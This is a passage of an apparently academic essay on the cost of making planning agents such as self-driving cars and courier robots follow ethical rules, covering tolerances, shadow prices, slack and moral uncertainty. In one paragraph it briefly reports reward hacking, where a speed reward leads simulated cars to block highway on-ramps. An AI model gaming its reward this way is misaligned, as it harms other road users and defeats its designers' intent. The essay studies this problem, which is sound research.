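All of these baselines measure value by travel time alone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a much broader notion of a good drive, which may include progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger comfort, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. One of its eight checks for flaws in a reward is to look for missing attributes, because an agent is indifferent to any outcome its reward leaves out.

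Svegliato and colleagues deliberately leave harm out of the reward to keep ethics out of it. But the calculated price of morality would then be the same whether slowing down near a school prevented a child's death or nothing at all.

Adding crashes to the model would not be enough to change this. On the mile-long school street from the first section, driving past a crowded pavement at 35 mph instead of 15 saves 137 seconds. If a crash delayed the car by an hour and the reward still counted only time, the planner would slow down only if speeding raised the chance of a crash by more than 137 ÷ 3,600, or 3.8 percentage points. That is about one extra crash in every 26 trips. Below that threshold, the planner would keep speeding, because the reward does not count the injury to the pedestrian.

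Nashed and colleagues come closer to counting harm in their lane-merging study, because their ethical constraints take account of other drivers and one version of the task includes a chance of causing an accident. But the car still receives a reward of minus one for every time step until it merges. An accident could lower the car's task value only by delaying it, so the price of morality again excludes any benefit to other drivers from the car's restraint.

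One remedy is to put harm into the reward. Knox and colleagues explore driving rewards in units of money, which would let a designer subtract the cost of injuries from the benefit of a faster trip. If that cost were high enough, the unconstrained car would slow down by itself, and a rule requiring it to slow down would have a price of zero. However, the designer would then have to put a monetary value on an injury, the kind of conversion that Svegliato and colleagues set out to avoid.

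Another remedy is to report harm separately. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trains a driving agent on recorded traffic that includes cyclists and pedestrians, and evaluates both ethical risk and driving quality. It finds that the agent reduces ethical risk compared with baseline methods while maintaining driving performance. With both measures, a developer can compare the time lost with the reduction in risk. The 2021 simulations can't measure that reduction because their pedestrians are never at risk.

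### Constraints against hand-edited rewards

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether developers find a separate constraint easier to use than a reward edited by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the common approach to reward design as trial and error. A designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward to remove unwanted incentives. In the paper's driving example, a reward for average speed, meant to keep traffic flowing, could lead cars to block highway on-ramps. Knox and colleagues judged that at least 13 of 19 published rewards for self-driving cars contained hints about how to drive, as opposed to measures of how well the drive went. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

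The seven planning and robotics experts in the user study had worked with Markov decision processes but had no background in ethics. They received a working model of the city and had to make the car drive to the office from any starting location under two requirements:

- The car may drive over the limit in light traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average.
- The car must never drive over the limit in heavy traffic.

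Each expert did this twice, in random order, once by editing the reward and once by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance. Svegliato and colleagues then compared the policies by travel time and number of violations, averaged over ten simulated trips.

With duties, every policy met the requirements, used exactly the one permitted violation and was as fast as the requirements allowed. With edited rewards, most policies either went faster but had more than one violation per trip, or had fewer than one but took longer than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with edited rewards.

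*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) suggests one reason for the failures. It observes that experts typically judge how good each action is in each state separately. A learning algorithm maximizes the total over the whole task, so judgements that look sensible individually can produce the wrong behaviour. In the driving study, the requirement applied to the total number of violations in a trip, which is especially hard to express one road at a time.

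Part of the difficulty may be impossible for any expert to overcome. As with the courier that may cut through the ward on one trip in ten, the best policy under a limit on averages can depend on where the trip starts. A car two streets from the office should use its one violation there, while a car from across town might save more time by using it earlier. But a single reward leads both cars to drive the last two streets the same way, because the model doesn't record where a trip began. If each expert wrote one reward for all the starting locations, as the set-up implies, no reward could have produced the best policy from every location. A planner that solves the constrained problem separately for each starting location avoids this difficulty.

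The requirements also suited the method based on duties, because they limited the average number of violations, which is almost exactly what that method takes as input. An expert could set a penalty of 1 for each minor violation, a tolerance of 1 and a prohibitive penalty for speeding in heavy traffic, and leave the rest to the planner. A requirement such as "never exceed the limit on a city street" would have been a fairer test, since an expert could also enforce it with one large penalty in the reward. The result is good evidence that constraints are better for limits on averages, but weaker evidence that they are better in general.

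The sample of seven participants is also very small. The random order helps separate the effect of the method from that of practice, but seven people can't be divided evenly between two orders. Svegliato and colleagues give only the mean times, so a reader can't tell whether most of the experts were quicker with duties or one or two had great difficulty with the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had 14 robotics experts design rewards for simplified driving tasks, over four rounds with each of three methods, and counted violations such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. That study was still small, and it compared different ways of designing rewards, so it can't confirm the advantage of constraints.

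## How the price changes as a rule is loosened

The experts in the user study had to limit the car to one violation per trip on average. Such a limit sets a tolerance, the amount of violation that a constraint allows, and a tolerance of zero is a ban.

Svegliato and colleagues define the duty rule as a limit on the undiscounted sum of penalties for neglected duties, but their linear program discounts those penalties. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a violation ten steps into a trip counts about a third as much as one at the start. A policy that satisfies the program can therefore exceed the stated tolerance, especially on long trips.

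The shadow price is the task value gained per unit of tolerance when the tolerance rises slightly. Suppose the hospital lets the courier robot go through the ward with probability p on each delivery from S. The average delivery takes 10p + 14(1 − p) minutes, so the start-state price is 4(1 − p) minutes. The tolerance is p expected entries per delivery, and the shadow price is 4 minutes per expected entry. Once the tolerance reaches one entry per delivery, the robot always goes through the ward and the shadow price is zero.

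### Why each loosening gains less

The courier has only one kind of violation, so each equal increase in tolerance saves it the same amount of time. The car on the school street can break the rule on a crowded morning, which saves 137 seconds, or on a quiet one, which saves 41, and each breach counts once. The next table gives the start-state price, averaged over both kinds of morning, when the rule limits the expected number of breaches per trip.

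| Breaches allowed per trip | When the car speeds | Price | Shadow price of further loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 60 s | 137 s per breach |
| 0.1 | half of crowded mornings | 47 s | 137 s per breach |
| 0.2 | all crowded mornings | 33 s | 41 s per breach |
| 0.6 | all crowded mornings, half of quiet ones | 16 s | 41 s per breach |
| 1 | always | 0 s | 0 |

The price can't rise as the tolerance grows, because any policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. It falls by shrinking steps because the planner uses the tolerance first where each unit saves the most time. The general proof comes from the linear program. Take the best occupancy measures for two tolerances, τ₁ and τ₂, and average them. The flow constraint is a weighted sum, so the averaged counts still satisfy it. They use the average of the two tolerances and earn the average of the two values. The best policy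 at the average tolerance must do at least as well. The same argument works for any weighted average, so for every λ between 0 and 1

P(λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂) ≤ λP(τ₁) + (1 − λ)P(τ₂)

where P(τ) is the start-state price at tolerance τ. A curve with this property is convex: it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Because the program is linear, the curve consists of straight pieces, and the shadow price changes only at the corners.

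A shadow price is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large change in the rule. If the first figure in the table held across the whole change, allowing one breach per trip would save the car 137 seconds, but it saves 60.

The shadow price also depends on how the rule counts violations. If a breach on a crowded morning counted as ten, it would save 13.7 seconds per unit of tolerance, against 41 on a quiet morning. A tolerance of 0.8 would then let the car speed on every quiet morning and on no crowded one. Speeding on quiet mornings saves more time per unit of tolerance once a crowded breach counts for more than 137 ÷ 41, or about 3.3, quiet ones. A developer who wants a loosened rule to protect the children therefore has to set the weights as well as the limit.

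### Why the best policy may need to act at random

A courier robot that may enter the ward on one delivery in ten has only two deterministic policies from S: always go through the ward or always go round it. Always going through means entering on every delivery, so without randomisation the robot gains nothing from a looser rule until the tolerance reaches 1. If it goes through with probability 0.1, it saves an average of 0.4 minutes per delivery already at a tolerance of 0.1.

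Eitan Altman set out the general theory of such problems in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With one cap on violations, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, and each further cap adds at most one more random choice. This is because a linear program that has an optimal solution has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints, not counting the conditions that the unknowns can't be negative. The planner's program has one flow constraint for each state and one constraint for each cap. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive count, so with one cap at most one state can have two.

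The simulated car fits this pattern. At a tolerance of 9, its only random choice is whether to speed on the first road in light traffic.

Svegliato and colleagues also describe how to turn the counts into a deterministic policy by picking the most frequent action in each state. This is safe under a ban but can fail under a cap. A courier with a tolerance of 0.1 would always go round the ward and leave its allowance unused. With a tolerance of 0.6, it would always go through the ward and break the limit.

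A random policy may seem a strange way to respect patients, since chance decides who loses sleep. A cap on the average also doesn't limit disturbances on any particular night. The robot could instead enter on every tenth delivery, which gives the same average without randomness, but then its model must include a count of its deliveries.

### The driving prices fit the curve

The duties rows of the driving table allow a check, because the same car made each trip with tolerances of 3, 6 and 9. Svegliato and colleagues did not run a tolerance of zero, but its prices must match those for the long list of forbidden states, because a car that may never neglect a duty must drive exactly as it does under that list. The next table shows how many percentage points the price falls each time the tolerance is raised.

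| Change in tolerance | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 5.06 | 5.83 | 3.62 |
| 3 to 6 | 4.11 | 4.72 | 2.93 |
| 6 to 9 | 4.05 | 4.65 | 2.50 |

The steps shrink on all three trips, as convexity requires. This is consistent with the published figures being losses from the start of the trip, although using the largest loss over all states could also produce the pattern.

If the price kept falling at its latest rate, it would reach zero at a tolerance of about 15 on the first trip, 14 on the second and 32 on the third. Because the price is convex, its fall can only slow down, so the true figures are at least that high. Svegliato and colleagues don't publish the penalties for each neglected duty, so readers can't convert these tolerances into a number of speeding incidents.

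### When a looser rule raises the maximum

As a rule is loosened, the price measured from the start state falls in smaller and smaller steps. The price of morality as originally defined, the largest loss over all states, can instead rise.

Suppose the hospital has three docks and each delivery is equally likely to start from any of them. From dock A, the route through the ward saves 10 minutes and puts the robot among the patients for 2 minutes. From either dock B or dock C, it saves 6 minutes and puts the robot there for 1.5 minutes. The rule limits the total ward time for three deliveries, one from each dock, and the robot is not allowed to choose routes at random.

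| Ward time allowed | Docks that use the ward | Mean price | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | none | 7.33 min | 10 min |
| 1.5 min | B or C | 5.33 min | 10 min |
| 2 min | A | 4 min | 6 min |
| 3 min | B and C | 3.33 min | 10 min |
| 3.5 min | A and one other | 2 min | 6 min |
| 5 min | all | 0 min | 0 min |

Raising the limit from 2 minutes to 3 lowers the mean price from 4 minutes to 3.33, because two shortcuts that save 6 minutes each save more in total than one that saves 10. But dock A loses its shortcut, so the maximum price rises from 6 minutes to 10. A developer who reported only the maximum would conclude that the looser rule had a higher price. Without randomisation, even the mean falls unevenly. The first 1.5 minutes of ward time lower it by 2 minutes, and the next half minute lowers it by another 1.33, which is twice the rate.

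Randomising solves most of the problem. With a limit of 3, the robot would keep using the ward from dock A and spend the extra minute on some of the deliveries from B and C. The mean price would fall to 2.67 however the robot divided that minute between the two docks, but the maximum would be between 4 and 6, depending on the division. Because different divisions give the same mean, the maximum can still rise when the limit is loosened. With a limit of 4, an even division leaves a loss of 2 minutes at both B and C, but with a limit of 4.1, a planner that served B first would leave a loss of 3.6 minutes at C.

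### The shadow price as an exchange rate

A penalty in the reward fixes an exchange rate between the task and the rule before the planner starts. A cap produces one as a result. If the courier loses λ minutes of reward for each entry and goes through the ward with probability p, its expected score from S is

−(14 − 4p) − λp = −14 + (4 − λ)p

For any λ below 4, the score rises with p, so the robot always goes through the ward and the penalty changes nothing. For any λ above 4, the robot never goes through it, so the penalty works as a ban. At exactly 4, the shadow price, every p gives the same score. The capped policy is then optimal, but it ties with the others, so the robot still needs the cap to choose it. Standard linear programming software returns the shadow price with the solution, so a developer who has set a cap can look up the penalty rate it implies.

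The hospital should ban entry if it values an undisturbed ward at more than 4 minutes of courier time per entry, and drop the limit if it values it at less. A cap of one in ten makes sense only if the value is exactly 4 minutes. On the school street, a limit of 0.2 breaches per trip is consistent with any value between 41 and 137 seconds per breach, because that limit is at a corner of the curve.

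This reasoning assumes that each violation does the same harm as the last. But patients may sleep through an occasional visit and suffer badly from nightly ones. A limit of one entry in ten could then be sensible at many exchange rates, and the shadow price would measure what the courier gains from one more entry but not how the hospital values it.

### The smallest penalty that works

A developer who wants full compliance from an agent that learns by trial and error may still prefer a penalty, because standard learning algorithms maximise a single reward. The developer then needs to know how large to make it. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar calculate this size with a method they call ethical embedding.

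They start with two rewards, one for the agent's own task and one for ethics. The ethical reward combines punishments for breaking norms with bonuses for praiseworthy acts. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, base this division on the philosophical idea that some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory. A policy is ethical if it achieves the best possible score on both parts. Among the ethical policies, the ethical-optimal ones have the highest task value, so they correspond to the optimal moral policy. The task is to find a weight w such that every policy that maximises

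task reward + w × ethical reward

is ethical-optimal.

Such a weight always exists if at least one ethical policy does. A finite Markov decision process has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical one scores lower on ethics than an ethical policy in some state, so a large enough weight makes that shortfall exceed any gain on the task. The largest of these weights works for all of them.

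To find the smallest weight, the algorithm first computes the policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight. It then takes the two with the highest ethical value and finds the weight at which their total scores are equal. Any larger weight makes the most ethical policy optimal. The algorithm can ignore the other policies because, by convexity, each further step towards compliance gives up more task value per unit of ethical value gained than the one before, so the last step needs the largest weight.

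Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test the method on a small grid game. Garbage blocks one agent's path while a second agent walks beside the first. The first agent can shove the garbage aside, possibly onto the second, or push it to a wastebasket. It loses 1 point per step and earns 20 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.7. It also loses 10 ethical points for hitting the second agent and earns 10 for using the wastebasket. Three policies are each optimal for some weight on the ethical points.

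| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores ethics | 4.67 | −5 | up to 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting the neighbour | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to the wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The start-state price of the ethical policy is 4.08, or 87% of the value of the policy that ignores ethics. Avoiding the neighbour accounts for 3.24 of this, and the praiseworthy trip to the wastebasket for the remaining 0.84. The percentage is this large because of heavy discounting. The values match those of an agent that takes four steps to arrive when it ignores ethics and six when it behaves well.

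With the weight set at 0.71, a standard learning algorithm settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 rounds of the game. The ethical policy's total score exceeded the runner-up's by only about 0.01. Choosing the smallest weight that still favors the ethical policy interferes least with learning, but a small error in the model could mean that weight is too low.

The smallest weight that enforces a complete ban is the shadow price at a tolerance of zero, which is 4 minutes for the courier and 137 seconds on the school street. A longer street would need a larger penalty. Calculating this weight also gives the value of the best compliant policy, so embedding is mostly useful for passing the result to a learning algorithm.

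Unlike a strict rule, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' formal definition of an ethical policy requires only the best attainable ethical score, which may be negative. If every route hurt someone, the definition would count the least harmful one as ethical, whereas a ban on harm would be unrealizable and so have no defined price.

### Fixing the loss instead of the harm

A designer may have a better idea of how much delay users will accept than of how much harm to allow, and the reverse method therefore starts from the delay. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, rank an agent's objectives by importance and let the planner optimise them in turn. The planner may give up a fixed amount of value, called the slack, on one objective to do better on the next.

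*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) puts the task first and the avoidance of harm second. It addresses harms the designer overlooked, such as a robot dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. The agent first learns which actions are harmful from human feedback or by exploring. The planner then causes as little harm as it can within the slack, which is how far task performance may fall below the optimum. This method doesn't need a weight to convert between time and the cost of cleaning a rug, which have different units.

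With a slack of δ minutes, up to 4, the courier robot can reduce its probability of entering the ward to 1 − δ/4. A slack of 3.6 minutes therefore produces the same behaviour as a tolerance of one entry in ten. Both methods trace the same curve if the planner limits the average loss from the start and may randomise.

The 2020 paper also includes an algorithm for the smallest slack that avoids all harm. It solves the task with and without the harmful actions, then takes the difference between the two start-state values. That difference is the start-state price of a ban, although the paper doesn't use that term. If the agent can't finish the task without harm, the algorithm returns infinity.

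In simulations of box pushing and driving on 15-by-15 grids, the required slack was within 15% of the expected cost of the task in most cases where the agent could avoid harm. This low figure is partly due to the design of the driving task, where the harm is splashing through puddles at high speed and crossing a square slowly costs 2 units instead of 1. The price therefore can't exceed the number of puddles on the fastest route. In the box task, as slack rose from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount, harm tended to fall while the cost of the task changed little.

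The planner applies the slack one decision at a time, discarding any action that loses more than (1 − γ)δ compared with the best one. This keeps the total discounted loss within δ even if the agent loses the maximum at every step. But with γ at 0.95, as in these experiments, a single decision can use only a twentieth of the slack. If going round the ward loses the courier 4 minutes in the single decision at S, a slack of 4 minutes would not allow it. Applied literally, the filter would require a slack of 80 minutes.

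Another weakness is that the planner uses all the slack it has, even when the last part does little good. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe an agent that needs a slack of 50% of the task's value to avoid all harm, when a slack of 25% would leave an expected penalty of only three units. They note that users may not want to double the loss for so small a gain. The designer could see from a shadow price how bad that exchange is, but the planner does not use one.

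The order of priorities also limits where slack is appropriate. On the school street, obeying the rule on every crowded morning delays the car by 27 seconds on average. A car with a slack of 20 seconds would have to speed past the children on some of those mornings, because staying within the slack comes first. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar acknowledge in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that the approach is unsuitable for safety-critical harm for this reason. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to teams of agents whose tasks are independent but whose side effects depend on what the others do. In two simulated settings, agents that coordinated within the slack reduced harm more than agents that did not.

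Someone still has to choose the slack, and the evidence on what users will accept is thin. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports an online survey with 183 valid responses about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the walls and 183 about a self-driving car that brakes harshly or drives fast over potholes. People were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, to avoid these effects. They were more willing for the car, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads. A designer can't work out from this how many minutes of delay to allow. Respondents were also imagining their own discomfort or their own walls, so the survey gives little evidence of how much delay a passenger would accept to protect a stranger on the pavement.

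## How the price depends on the moral theory

A tolerance or a slack adjusts a rule that the developer has already chosen, and that rule usually comes from a moral theory. A developer choosing between theories might want to know which has the lowest price, but the published figures can't be used to rank them. Each figure is the price of one way of writing a theory as a constraint, and two ways of writing the same theory can have prices that differ by a factor of four.

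### One theory, several prices

In the simulated city, the long list of forbidden states and the cautious examples have the same price on every trip, because the fastest policy is the same under both rules. But the theories behind them, divine command theory and virtue ethics, differ on why an act is right, and the two rules permit different conduct. The list lets the car drive 10 mph below the limit on an empty road, which no cautious model driver does.

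The prices would probably differ on another map. The list permits whatever it doesn't forbid, whereas the imitation rule permits only what some model driver has done. If the city opened a shortcut, a car with the list could use it at once, but a car that imitates would have to wait until a model driver had taken it. Until then, the price of imitation would be higher, because the amoral car would already be using the shortcut.

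The settings within a theory can also change which rule has the higher price. On every trip, Ross's duties have a higher price than a simple ban on speeding at a tolerance of 3 (16.07% against 14.55% on the first trip) and a lower price at a tolerance of 9. At 6, the duties' price is lower by 2.59 and 3.53 percentage points on the first two trips and higher by 1.25 points on the third. If the price falls evenly between the published tolerances, the two rules have the same price at a tolerance of about 4 on the first two trips and 7.5 on the third. Ross's theory doesn't specify a tolerance, so a developer's choice can put the price of the duties above or below that of the ban.

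The proactive examples produce the widest gap. Adding them could not raise the price under the imitation rule as Svegliato and colleagues define it. On the second trip, however, the published price rises from 22.35% to 94.43%, presumably because the simulated car had to satisfy both groups of drivers.

The notation may explain the mismatch. The paper combines the examples with a union, as it does the forbidden states. Adding forbidden states makes a rule stricter, but adding permitted examples makes it looser.

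Virtue ethics could plausibly allow a car to do what some good driver would do, or only what would satisfy every kind of good driver. The theory doesn't settle which reading is right, and on the second trip the stricter one more than quadruples the price.

### Three principles in a merging lane

The 2021 study of moral communities, by Nashed and colleagues, compares three other theories in a single driving task. Two lanes narrow to one, and a car in the lane with the right of way can either continue or let a car from the other lane in first. It loses one point for every time step until it has merged, so without an ethical rule it always continues. The main comparison uses a small version of the problem with up to two cars in each lane. Each principle has a tolerance:

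- Act utilitarianism requires the car to choose, in every state, an action whose total expected value for the other drivers is within the tolerance of the best total available.
- The Golden Rule forbids any action that lowers any one driver's expected value by more than the tolerance.
- The veil of ignorance, based on John Rawls's idea that people should judge a society without knowing their own place in it, requires the car's prospects to be within the tolerance of other drivers' prospects in situations that differ only in "veiled" features, such as which lane a driver is in.

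The table shows which tolerances produce each type of policy. It covers only policies that don't involve chance.

| Principle | No policy exists | Always lets others in | Varies with the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | never | never | 0 to 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | 0 to 0.50 | never | never | 0.50 and above |
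| Veil over the lane | 0 to 1.69 | never | never | 1.69 and above |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | 0 to 1.50 | never | never | 1.50 and above |
| Veil over both | 0 to 1.78 | never | never | 1.78 and above |

At a tolerance of 1, the utilitarian car always gives way, the Golden Rule car never does, and the veil of ignorance allows no policy. The utilitarian tolerance applies to a total over all the other drivers, the Golden Rule tolerance to one driver's loss from one decision, and the veil tolerance to a gap between drivers. Setting them to the same number therefore doesn't make the theories equally strict, and there is no obvious conversion that would.

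The utilitarian rule also departs from utilitarianism in a way that probably raises its price. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare, including the agent's. As the paper describes the experiment, the moral community consists of the other vehicles, so the total leaves out the car's own delay. If the total included that delay, the car would give way only when the other vehicles gained more than it lost.

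The veil of ignorance has no middle range, and the way the principle is written explains why. In the paper's worked example, the other drivers' prospects are fixed numbers taken from the amoral policy. Let V(s) be the amoral value of state s. Suppose that, among all pairs of states that differ only in veiled features, the largest gap is between a state x in the slow lane and a state y in the fast lane:

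G = V(y) − V(x)

The rule compares the car's value in x with another driver's fixed value, V(y). No policy can give the car more than V(x) in x, so the gap is at least G. If the tolerance is below G, no policy complies and the price is undefined. If it is G or more, the amoral policy already complies and the price is zero. This holds for random policies too. The rule can't make a driver in the fast lane share the advantage, because the car's actions don't change the values assigned to the other drivers.

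### When the policy changes and the price does not

As the tolerance of the utilitarian rule grows, the planner sometimes finds a policy that does better on the task while the price of morality stays the same. Nashed and colleagues explain that the improvement comes in states other than the one that sets the price. The same thing happens in the school street example. If the developer lets the car drive at 35 miles per hour on quiet mornings but still requires 15 on crowded ones, the 41-second loss disappears, but the largest loss, which sets the price, is still 137 seconds.

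The same costly action also sets the price under the utilitarian rule and the Golden Rule, although the only policy they share is to always continue. Equal prices in the driving table came from identical driving, but in the merging lane two cars can behave differently at the same price. A developer therefore can't infer from equal prices that two theories agree.

### Why the utilitarian rule always has a solution

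The utilitarian rule compares the available actions with one another. Each state has finitely many actions, so at least one has the highest total value for the other drivers. Any such action complies even at a tolerance of zero. Choosing one in every state gives a compliant policy, so the system is always realizable.

The Golden Rule instead compares each action with a fixed limit, and sometimes every action exceeds it. In the version with added accident risk, if the tolerance is below 0.5, there is at least one state where the expected harm to another driver is too great whatever the car does, so the planner returns no policy. Nashed and colleagues consider this an advantage because it prompts developers to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

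The price of the utilitarian rule has no upper limit because the rule ranks actions without regard to the car's task. If waiting is always best for the others, the car waits forever, like the courier robot that could only wait at its dock.

A developer could limit the price by also requiring the car to merge within a certain time, but the combined rule might have no solution, a problem the utilitarian rule alone avoids. The ranking also puts no limit on the loss to any one driver. An action that saves three drivers two steps each and delays a fourth by five has a positive total, but the Golden Rule would forbid it at any tolerance below 5.

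### Obeying two theories at once

Developers may want a system to satisfy several stakeholders' moral theories at once. Adding a rule cannot lower the start-state price, so the price of obeying two theories together is at least as high as the price of obeying either one alone.

The combined price can equal that minimum. A car that had to obey the long list and also imitate the cautious drivers would have a price of 21.13% on the first trip, the same as for either rule alone. But the separate prices don't limit how high the combined price can be, as in the example where the hospital closed both of the courier robot's routes. Two theories may also be realizable separately but not together. If one forbids all theft and the other requires a man to get medicine that he can only steal, a policy can comply with either theory but not with both.

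This way of combining theories doesn't account for how confident anyone is in them. A stakeholder can add a theory they think has a 5% chance of being right, and the system will follow it as strictly as the others.

### Planning under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, let confidence in each moral theory affect the plan. They give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence and adds the results.

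Suppose a theory counts speeding past a crowded pavement as equivalent to a 200-second delay, and the developer gives the theory a credence of 0.6. The effective penalty is then 120 seconds, and speeding saves 137 seconds, so the car speeds. At a credence of 0.7, the penalty is 140 seconds and the car slows down. Doubt about the theory reduces the effective penalty, and the rule has no price once the penalty falls below the time saved.

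This method needs a common scale. If one theory's scores are a million times larger than another's only because its units are smaller, that theory determines the choice whenever they conflict. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology (which judges acts by rules) share a scale, so they let the theories vote. Each theory gets an equal voting budget, and its votes count in proportion to its credence.

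They test two voting systems on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. In "Nash voting", the theories compete as players in a game, each using its votes to get the outcome it ranks highest. When the agent faced a single such decision, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. Nash voting also did not choose a compromise option that was neither theory's favourite.

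"Variance voting" rescales each theory's preferences so that they have the same spread. It found the compromise and responded to the number of people at risk. But its result could change when the researchers added a "doomsday" option that neither theory would choose. Doomsday was so bad on the utilitarian scale that it widened the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological scores. Rescaling then shrank the utilitarian vote on the remaining options, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley.

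These agents have no task apart from ethics, so the experiments don't measure a price. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) doesn't measure one either, because it replaces the task reward with counts of good and harm. Its agent first minimizes harm, then maximizes good. If a developer added a task to the trolley agents, the price would probably depend on quirks of the voting system. With two theories under Nash voting, it could jump from one theory's price to the other's when the agent's credence in a theory passed one half. Under variance voting, it could change when the developer added an option that the agent would never choose.

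*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) does include the cost of the task. Its planner handles several moral theories, which stakeholders may rank or leave equal. It evaluates a policy by looking back from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against the policy if, according to one of the theories, another policy led to a better outcome and had been expected to do better. The policy's "non-acceptability" is the probability of such outcomes, weighted by the number of objections to each. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, so it returns a policy even when strict constraints would rule them all out.

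The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. With Hal's welfare and Carla's ranked equally, the planner has Hal steal, and the policy's non-acceptability, which reflects the objections to it, is 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on theft at the same rank creates a conflict between theories that raises this to 0.237, but Hal still steals. Replacing the ban with a milder rule that permits theft with compensation gives 0.147. If the ban were a strict constraint, Hal would have to go without the insulin.

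The planner can also have a budget, which Kolker and colleagues describe as the cost an agent is willing to spend on morality before it reaches its goal. The budget limits the total cost of the task, so the amount left for ethics is the budget minus the minimum policy cost. In the test, the goal is for Hal to get insulin, each ten-minute step costs 1, and the budget is 18.5.

The planner discards every policy that exceeds the budget before it compares the rest on ethical grounds. When Carla's welfare ranks first and there is no budget, Hal must stay at home and her expected loss is zero. With the budget, her expected loss is 0.77, and Hal steals even when the absolute ban is among the top-ranked theories. The non-acceptability of this policy is still zero, because every policy that would have spared Carla has already been discarded and cannot count against the theft. A developer who read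 only the final score would conclude that nothing was wrong with the policy.

### Does a high price count against a theory?

Philosophers have long argued that a moral theory can be too demanding. This "demandingness objection" is aimed mainly at consequentialism, which in its standard form requires people to do whatever produces the best overall results. Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* illustrates the objection's appeal with Harriet Tubman, who repeatedly risked her life to rescue people from slavery. She could perhaps have made one more journey, but a theory on which that made her conduct wrong would seem unfit for human beings.

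The demandingness objection suggests a similar inference about planners, that if a theory makes a car 94% slower, perhaps it is the wrong theory. Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007) gives a reason to doubt this inference. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, which many people think is too much to ask. But a theory that lets Joe refuse allows Sally to die, and her loss is larger than his would be if he gave the kidney.

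Anyone who calls only the first theory demanding counts the burdens that a theory requires an agent to bear but ignores those it allows to fall on others. Sobel argues that anyone who draws this distinction has already rejected consequentialism. The objection that consequentialism is too demanding presupposes the distinction, so it can't be the basic reason for rejecting the theory. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* makes the point from Sally's side, arguing that the rival theory is even more demanding of her. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding* (2016) applies it to charity, where moderate views of what the rich owe the poor leave the poor with very heavy burdens.

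The price of morality also gives a rule no credit for the harm it prevents. In the merging lane, suppose that giving way delays the car by two steps but saves the next driver two steps and the driver behind one. The price of the rule is two steps, although traffic as a whole saves one. A car that always continues has a price of zero, even though it delays the other two drivers by three steps in total.

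Ordinary morality can also have a high price. Sobel notes that Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even to save her own life, and supporters of the objection accept this. A ban on driving through a crowd would have a very high price when a car's trip is urgent, but few people would conclude that the ban was wrong.

A defender of the objection could reply that what matters is how much a person gives up over a lifetime, since consequentialism makes demands far more often than its rivals. Sobel answers that if everyone complied, the average person's lifetime benefit would be at least as high under consequentialism as under any other theory. Similarly, in the merging lane, a rule with a positive price for one car can save every driver time if they all follow it. The published prices hold the other drivers' behaviour fixed, but if the three drivers took turns in each position and always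 gave way, each would lose two steps in one merge and gain three in total over the other two.

Sobel also discusses why an agent's own sacrifices might deserve special weight. Morality may have to give the agent strong reasons to comply, and a large enough sacrifice might outweigh them. This reason doesn't transfer easily to a planner, which complies because its program excludes every other policy. It may still apply to the people harmed by the delay. For example, a courier robot loses nothing it cares about by taking a detour, but a patient may be waiting for the laboratory result.

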